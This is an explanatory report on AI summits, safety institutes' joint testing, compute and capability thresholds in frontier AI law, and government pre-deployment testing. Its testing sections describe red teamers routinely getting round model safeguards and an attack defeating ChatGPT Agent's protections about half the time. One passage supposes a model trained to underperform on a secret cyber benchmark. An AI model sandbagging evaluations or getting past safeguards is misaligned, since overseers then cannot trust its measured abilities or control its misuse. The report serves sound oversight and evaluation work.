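France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. One of the summit's goals was to attract investment, and it announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the following years, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. By contrast, a spokesperson for Britain said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance.

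The refusals were embarrassing, particularly for the government that had started the summits 15 months earlier. They probably did little harm to testing, which depended on agreements with companies and between institutes. The loss of the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds seems more serious. Governments do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds in Paris, so companies kept deciding for themselves how much risk was too much.

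India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described it as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards towards spreading AI's benefits around the world. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and found no concrete commitments in it. After more endorsements in the following days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, including all the G7 rich democracies. Britain and the United States were therefore signatories again, and China signed too.

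About three times as many governments endorsed this declaration as endorsed the Bletchley one, presumably in part because it required so little of them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that frontier developers, including Indian ones, also endorsed two voluntary commitments announced by the Indian government. But much of the summit dealt with money and supply chains. India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, and on the sidelines India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductors.

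### What has the network of institutes done?

The network that leaders proposed in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US Commerce and State Departments as hosts. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST, members announced a joint mission statement, a joint statement on risk assessments and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. They have since run three joint testing exercises.

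The November 2024 pilot exercise mainly checked whether different institutes could test a model in the same way. Members ran their tests on two software platforms, Inspect (which AISI built) and Moonshot, then compared methods and results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* focuses on procedure rather than the model's scores. Members learned from the early exercises that small changes in method can have a large effect on results. Two competent teams may therefore reach different answers about the same model, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on another country's test.

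In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise to test whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could miss weaknesses that matter to most of the world's people. Kenya and Singapore can help find them even though neither has an AI company to rival OpenAI.

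The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parallel strands. In the strand Singapore led, members gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools to see whether the models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. They ran the tests in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who spoke the languages checked those judgements.

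The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. One agent reached about 57% in its best language and the other about 35%, compared with about 99% for the best result in an earlier exercise based on conversation. Members cautioned that the exercises used different models and topics, and that the agent dataset was small. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that a model that refuses bad requests in chat will be equally careful when it can use tools. Safeguards were only marginally stronger in English overall, and for some tasks they were weaker than in other languages.

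One automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% of cases, and the other in 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Institutes would like to use models as judges because people cannot read every transcript, but error rates this high make the method unreliable without human checks.

AISI led the strand on cyberattacks. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models tasks from Cybench and InterCode, two public sets of hacking problems. They started from a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, then varied one setting at a time. Raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, made one model less accurate but barely affected the other. Doubling the text each model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no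 extra successes. AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, which could make better use of the extra tokens.

The models also ran into faults in the testers' software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores. This kind of error is worrying in a test for dangerous capabilities because it makes a model look safer than it is.

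The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The technical work continued. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives beforehand, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They had not agreed on how much to disclose when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

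The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and elicit a model's full capabilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members intend to cover agents in more detail next.

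This cooperation is useful, but it is limited to how to test models. None of the three exercises determined whether a model was fit for release, and members published the agent results without naming the models. The United States belongs to the network, but the published accounts of the language and agent exercises do not list it as a participant. American companies develop most of the models that the institutes most want to examine, so the network cannot replace direct agreements with those companies.

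### Which promises did governments and companies keep?

Governments have a fairly good record of keeping the summit promises that needed only money and staff. In February 2024, three months after Bletchley, Hogarth reported that AISI had begun pre-deployment testing. AISI also supplied the secretariat for the scientific report that countries had agreed at Bletchley to produce. An interim version came out in May 2024, and publication has continued since. Shared standards took much longer, and the 2026 guidance is only a beginning. Outsiders can't easily judge whether governments share their test results with each other, because many of the results are never published.

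The companies' most easily checked promise was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included France's Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, lists two partial efforts, IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before they signed, so the Seoul commitments can have prompted at most nine of the twelve companies that published one.

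The twelve published frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although setting thresholds was central to what they had promised in Seoul. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

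These scores need careful interpretation because Stelling and her colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice, and they assessed companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. A company could follow a vague framework conscientiously or ignore a detailed one. But impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each point would have scored 54%. Stelling and her colleagues also note that lawmakers in the EU and California have since built safety frameworks into their rules. This may prove to be the most important effect of the Seoul commitments, which were voluntary, because regulators can enforce those rules.

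Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a dispute over the promise of public reporting. Google published a six-page summary of the model's safety three weeks after releasing a public preview, and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and others had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. The reply did not establish whether AISI checked the model before its release.

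Google had a technical defence, because the companies had set no deadline for publishing safety information and had not defined when a "preview" counts as deployment. The parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their reading seems closer to the purpose of the commitments, because a preview that anyone can use exposes the public to the same risks as a full release. Other companies also disclosed little. Meta's account of Llama 4 was similarly brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

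Government testers' access to models has lasted better than public reporting. AISI was still examining new models in autumn 2026, although Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest one, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is again seeking an international agreement, this time through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will lead in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" on transparency, access and safe development, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI. G20 leaders would agree it at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027,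 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham acted partly on a letter from AISI. Its experts believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. He proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

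- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts is the most relevant to pre-deployment assessment. It leaves open the same points that Bletchley left vague: who the experts would be, whether they would see a model before its release, and what would happen if a developer refused. AISI may clarify some of these points, as Burnham has said it will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

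The obstacle is political, as President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only one AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. He posted this before Burnham named the Compact, so it is not a formal answer to the British plan, but it makes his attitude fairly clear. Politico's reporting, summarised in Greek in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests that few people know what form the Compact would take and that it would need both American and Chinese approval. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described something close to a "coalition of the willing". Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

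A coalition without the United States could agree on how to test models and still lack access to most of the important ones. If it included the United States but not China, it would leave out the developers of the best open-weight models. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. AISI can publish its draft standards without a treaty, and other institutes, including the American one, could try them out through the network AISI already coordinates.

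## Which models are covered?

Any law on frontier models needs some way of choosing which models it covers, though Governor Newsom objected to choosing them by cost and size. AISI doesn't need a fixed rule because it tests by agreement and can pick models one at a time, but a developer that faces fines needs to know in advance whether its models are covered. Lawmakers have based coverage on the computing power used in training, the capabilities a model shows, the size of its developer, or a decision by an official body. Most of their texts combine two or more of these criteria.

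### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Laws count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

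Several US texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. They include California's vetoed bill, two House texts from 2026, and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The Senate bill would make government testing compulsory, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the figure. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For a typical large language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the estimate is:

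C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

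This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the EU would presume the model dangerous enough to need special rules, while the US threshold would not cover it.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the share the Commission assumes in its examples, 10,000 of these chips would take about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

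The main practical advantage of a compute test is that it can give the regulator earlier notice than any capability test. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 84 days has to be planned, so the developer knows before it starts whether the model will cross the threshold and can tell the regulator. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before the main training run and accepts an error of up to 30%.

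### How a capable model stays under the line

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The far smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at both, and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Such models improve further when they have more time to reason about a question, but a test based on training compute does not count the computing they do at run time.

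More efficient training has a similar effect. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold can become too lax and miss more capable models. It can become too strict at the same time, because cheaper computing brings models that are no longer exceptional above it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the following months.

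Developers can avoid the threshold more deliberately through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission counts the operations a developer spends on generating private training data, including data it later discards, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24. The total of 9.2 × 10^24 is just below the EU threshold, although the student may have picked up much of the larger model's ability.

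The Commission may have an answer if one company owns both models, because it treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. That reasoning would not obviously apply to a rival that trained its own model on the larger model's outputs.

A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose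 AI models* (2025) noted. The threshold excludes firms that only adapt a model to their own documents, and probably also anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, since that takes far less compute.

A developer close to the threshold can also dispute what counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed training run counts twice if the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. The Commission has settled some of these questions, for example by letting developers exclude red teaming and experiments whose results they discard. But other governments may settle them differently, and a regulator that suspects undercounting will have to audit the developer's training records.

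Updating the threshold would help, and the AI Act tells the Commission to adjust it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so but that it had made no commitment, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still had 10^25. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need the approval of Congress. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would remove ordinary models from the law's scope, but the official would need to lower it if efficient training made small models dangerous.

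LawAI, a legal research institute, still considers compute an excellent first filter, but recommends adding capability evaluations, exemptions and different levels of duty. This seems right, because the main merits of a compute test are that it takes little effort and can be applied early.

### Contesting the EU presumption, and designation

A model that crosses the EU's compute threshold is presumed to present systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut that presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can submit arguments that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished.

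A developer's best argument will usually be that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission does not set that standard at a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as the field advances. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have a better case in late 2026 than two years earlier. It could not argue that good safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk the model still has.

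The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision so that the developer can respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria, listed in the Act's Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new, objective and detailed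 reasons. If the request fails, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Designation could cover a model distilled from a larger one, a cheaply trained model, a dangerous fine-tuned version, or a small model that becomes highly capable when given enough time to reason. But somebody has to notice the model first, and its developer has no duty to report it. A developer that wants to avoid attention can publish as little as possible about what its model can do. An open-weight model may also be designated only after thousands of people have downloaded it.

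### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers frontier models based only on their measured cyber capabilities and contains no compute figure. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The agencies were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

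The Director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with other officials. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether this means setting the threshold or deciding on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and criticises the arrangement because outside experts would be unable to catch the NSA's mistakes.

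A benchmark of this kind avoids the main weaknesses of a compute threshold. It can identify a capable model even if the model was trained with little compute or learned from a larger one. It also measures the effect of run-time reasoning, provided that testers give the model enough time and suitable tools. A fine-tuned version might need a fresh test. But a model that was poor at hacking and very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. Testers also have to test a model to find out whether it is covered, so capability is a slow and expensive first filter.

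A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly at them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But secrecy doesn't reduce developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger strengthens that incentive.

Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to know whether a model will be covered. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that they can decline to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label or see the benchmark behind it, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Koopman's complaint is fair, but the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation to label one before release.

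The administration reportedly completed its framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to outsiders. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, to the secret benchmark. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, and the government would not have to reveal any of the benchmark's tasks.

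### Revenue and spending

The US House texts set thresholds for both training compute and developer size. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft's binding requirements applied to "large frontier developers", with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and went to committee on 23 July, added a spending test. Under both texts, a company must also have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

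| Text and category | Revenue, including affiliates | AI spending, including affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| June draft: frontier developer | Over $50 million in the previous calendar year | No test |
| June draft: large frontier developer | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | No test | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
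| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |

A revenue minimum is easy to check and protects university groups and small start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company with $2 billion from investors and almost no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and fall outside the June draft. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a frontier developer, but not a "large" one until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent. Both texts also keep the compute threshold, so they leave out a rich company whose models are all distilled or efficient enough to stay below 10^26.

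The obvious way to avoid a size test is to divide the business among several companies, so both texts count affiliates. However, they define an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and do not mention direct control, presumably by mistake. A company could also stay below the June draft's limit by shifting income from one year to the next, which would be harder with a 36-month period.

### Should the law cover developers instead of models?

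Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the developer's size and drop the compute threshold. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and those firms change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

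Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reason is that much of the danger does not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, might work together on a task that none could manage alone. A rule about individual models would not cover these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. But a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate medicines one by one.

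Regulating developers rather than individual models also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Companies constantly retrain and combine their models, so lawmakers writing a rule for individual models would have to decide which changes are large enough to matter. A rule for developers could instead require regular reports on new capabilities in any of a company's models, with an extra report before a major decision. Companies might split themselves up to escape the rule, but banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and there are so few frontier firms that an attempt would be easy to notice.

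Dangerous capabilities may not stay limited to the developers that spend the most. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier could one day help many people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate such models. Distillation and open weights make this more likely. A group that spends $1 million retraining a powerful open model would fall far below a $1 billion threshold.

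Covering companies instead of models also creates a practical problem for testing before release. Even if a law covers OpenAI, a testing body still needs a rule for deciding which of OpenAI's models to test and when. A rule based on estimated training compute remains the easiest to apply before a model exists. Rules about theft, sabotage and internal use are better applied to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a law that covers companies based on their models and then regulates everything risky those companies do.

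## How does a government test an unreleased model?

Government testers usually have limited time with a new model before its release, so they do much of the work before they receive it. The process is easiest to follow in an assessment from late 2024, when AISI and CAISI (then called US AISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published a long technical report and a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model is obsolete, but the record is still useful because the institutes explained their methods as well as their scores.

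### Before the model arrives

The developer and the institute first agree on access, which is voluntary in both countries. The developer wants to keep details of its unreleased product from rivals. If it kept the testers' questions, a later model trained on them could score well without being more capable, so the AI Security Institute has suggested that developers promise not to log its tests. Within the institute, only staff on a named list can see the details of an exercise, and they use one code name for the company and another for the exercise. The testers' findings also need protection, since good testers learn how to draw out harmful abilities and get past safeguards.

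The testers then choose which risks to examine. In 2024 AISI concentrated on the risks that could do the most harm and on those where a government knows things that a company does not, as in national security. These included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people's beliefs, and models that act with little human oversight. For each risk, AISI tries to work out how a particular ability could lead to actual harm, and bases the test on that path. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should sound like an inexperienced person's, and testers may take them from recorded conversations. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between parts of cybersecurity, so a weak result in one part is little evidence that the model is weak in the others.

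Next, AISI writes down how it will run and score the tests, what it will compare the results with, and the general form of the findings. Researchers review and approve this plan before they receive the model. Scientists call this preregistration. It saves time when a release is close, and it makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Testers choose the final prompts and settings later because they can only adjust those once they have the model.

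Ideally, AISI would also decide before testing which score should cause alarm. In 2024 it was still working towards this. Without a threshold, testers have to judge afterwards how worrying a result is.

### What the developer hands over

AISI asks for both the version of a model that the developer intends to release and a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off and to train the model further. The developer's engineers can help by explaining which prompts and tools make the model perform best, and by sharing their own test results so that AISI can check its results against them.

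The final version of a model may not exist until shortly before release, so AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the one the public will use. Nobody had settled how similar it must be. The Claude assessment has a milder form of this problem because the institutes tested a pre-release version and warned that an updated one might produce different results.

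AISI designed its tests in tiers to make the most of the time. Automated tests cover many subjects in a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If a model appears more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area, specialists spend another one to two weeks examining it by hand. A large jump in ability, or a worrying finding, can lead to several weeks of expert red teaming and perhaps a trial with human participants. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it only works if the automated tests detect the dangerous models. AISI described whether they do as an open scientific question.

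### Four ways to test a model

Question sets are quick and cheap to run. For biology, CAISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, such as reading tables in scientific papers and working with DNA sequences. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), models already matched experts on many textbook questions, so testers would learn little from a slightly better score on those. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than PhD-level scientists in every category that CAISI tested except reading tables, but when CAISI gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the scientists on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

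Testers can learn more from open-ended questions, but these are harder to mark. AISI has another model mark the answers using a guide that experts wrote, and compares that model's marks with those of human experts. A good score is evidence that a model knows a subject or can solve problems in it, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out a job rather than only describe it. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it has done so far. The model reasons and then proposes an action, such as running a command. The software carries out the action on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches the limit on steps.

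Many cyber tests use a format called "capture the flag", in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. Software can check the answer, so testers can repeat the task many times. Success is direct evidence of a skill, but each task usually tests one skill on its own. To test a longer attack, AISI builds a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must complete many steps on several machines. AISI can count the steps each model completes, so it can learn from the test even when no model finishes.

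Human uplift trials, which compare people's work with and without the model, come closest to measuring the danger from misuse. Researchers have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how much time to give them and how to keep them motivated, since a bored volunteer may give up when a determined criminal would continue. They also need a harmless task that still resembles the dangerous one, which is particularly hard to find for weapons. A trial can show how much a given level of model ability helps people, and testers can then watch for that level with cheaper automated tests.

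In safeguard tests, red teamers can record how often they get round the model's protections, how much work it takes and how useful the answers are to someone with bad intentions. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the protections hold, because someone with more time or a new idea might succeed.

CAISI tested Claude's safeguards against publicly known attacks, while AISI also used attacks it had developed privately. Both found that they could routinely get round the version of the safeguards they tested. The institutes cautioned that these results did not establish how risky the model was. A developer may have other protections against misuse, and companies and countries differ on which requests count as harmful.

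### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a test because the instructions are unclear or a tool doesn't work, so testers try hard to help it succeed. In the Claude assessment, staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and read the results for anything that had held the model back. They then improved the prompts and the software before running the full tests. AISI keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks because tuning the set-up on the test tasks would make the model look more capable than it is. AISI may also give a model extra training or better scaffolding, depending on how skilled an attacker it has in mind.

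Even so, the institutes probably underestimated what Claude could do, because users would have far longer to learn how to get good results from it. The tests also cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks, and spending as much on the model as on a person might have produced better results.

The institutes compared Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of which were already public. The comparison gives a rough idea of what the new model would add to the abilities already available. The testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which could exaggerate Claude's lead over the OpenAI models. They accepted this risk because they did not want to miss a dangerous increase in ability.

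| Test in the 2024 assessment | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| AISI: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| CAISI: improving machine learning models (100% = the best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In CAISI's hacking test, 32.5% is 13 of 40 challenges and 35% is 14, so the two models were one challenge apart. The institutes expressed this uncertainty as a standard error:

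SE = s / √N

N is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the scores, or how much they vary from task to task. If each of the 40 challenges counts as solved or unsolved, the standard error for Claude's score is about 7 percentage points. This mostly reflects how much the score might have changed with a different set of challenges. The two hacking results in the table are therefore compatible, although Claude is slightly behind in one and ahead in the other.

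### From findings to fixes

AISI and CAISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. They published their results four weeks later, on 19 November, but AISI kept its biological findings secret. The institutes warned against reading their results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. Both had found ways round the model's safeguards, but their summary mentions no change to the model as a result of the tests.

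The next joint assessment covered OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This time the results came out 13 days after the release. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. Readers of both assessments could therefore compare the models' capabilities but not their safeguards.

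Better evidence of testers changing a product comes from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the two institutes on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other tools for its user. AISI began attacking their safeguards against biological misuse in May, according to the summary in *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI released the agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI tested roughly every week and had access to tools unavailable to the public, so OpenAI could repair a weakness and let AISI try again before release.

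CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and showed that an attack using them could get past the protections about half the time. OpenAI repaired both within one business day. A fix that quick would hardly delay a release, but a weakness that comes from how the developer trained the model may delay it longer.

Private testers also examined the agent. VentureBeat reported that red teamers' findings led OpenAI to redesign whole parts of it. The research organisation FAR.AI found only three partial weaknesses in 40 hours, but it criticised the agent's heavy reliance on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools. If that monitoring failed, there might be little else to stop an attack.

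Developers also act on their own tests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist cyber jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of its three GPT-5.6 models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The requests Astra did not refuse are one reason for the other safeguards, such as closer monitoring of accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

### Two years of results

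AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. By then AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the main results:

- The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.
- In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years of human experience.
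- Models could do software tasks that take a person an hour more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% two years earlier.
- Models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

The finding about laboratory work is probably the most important for biological weapons, because it shows what people managed to do with a model's help. Making a weapon would still take many more steps.

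AISI also found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. In a 2026 update, it said the doubling had sped up and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

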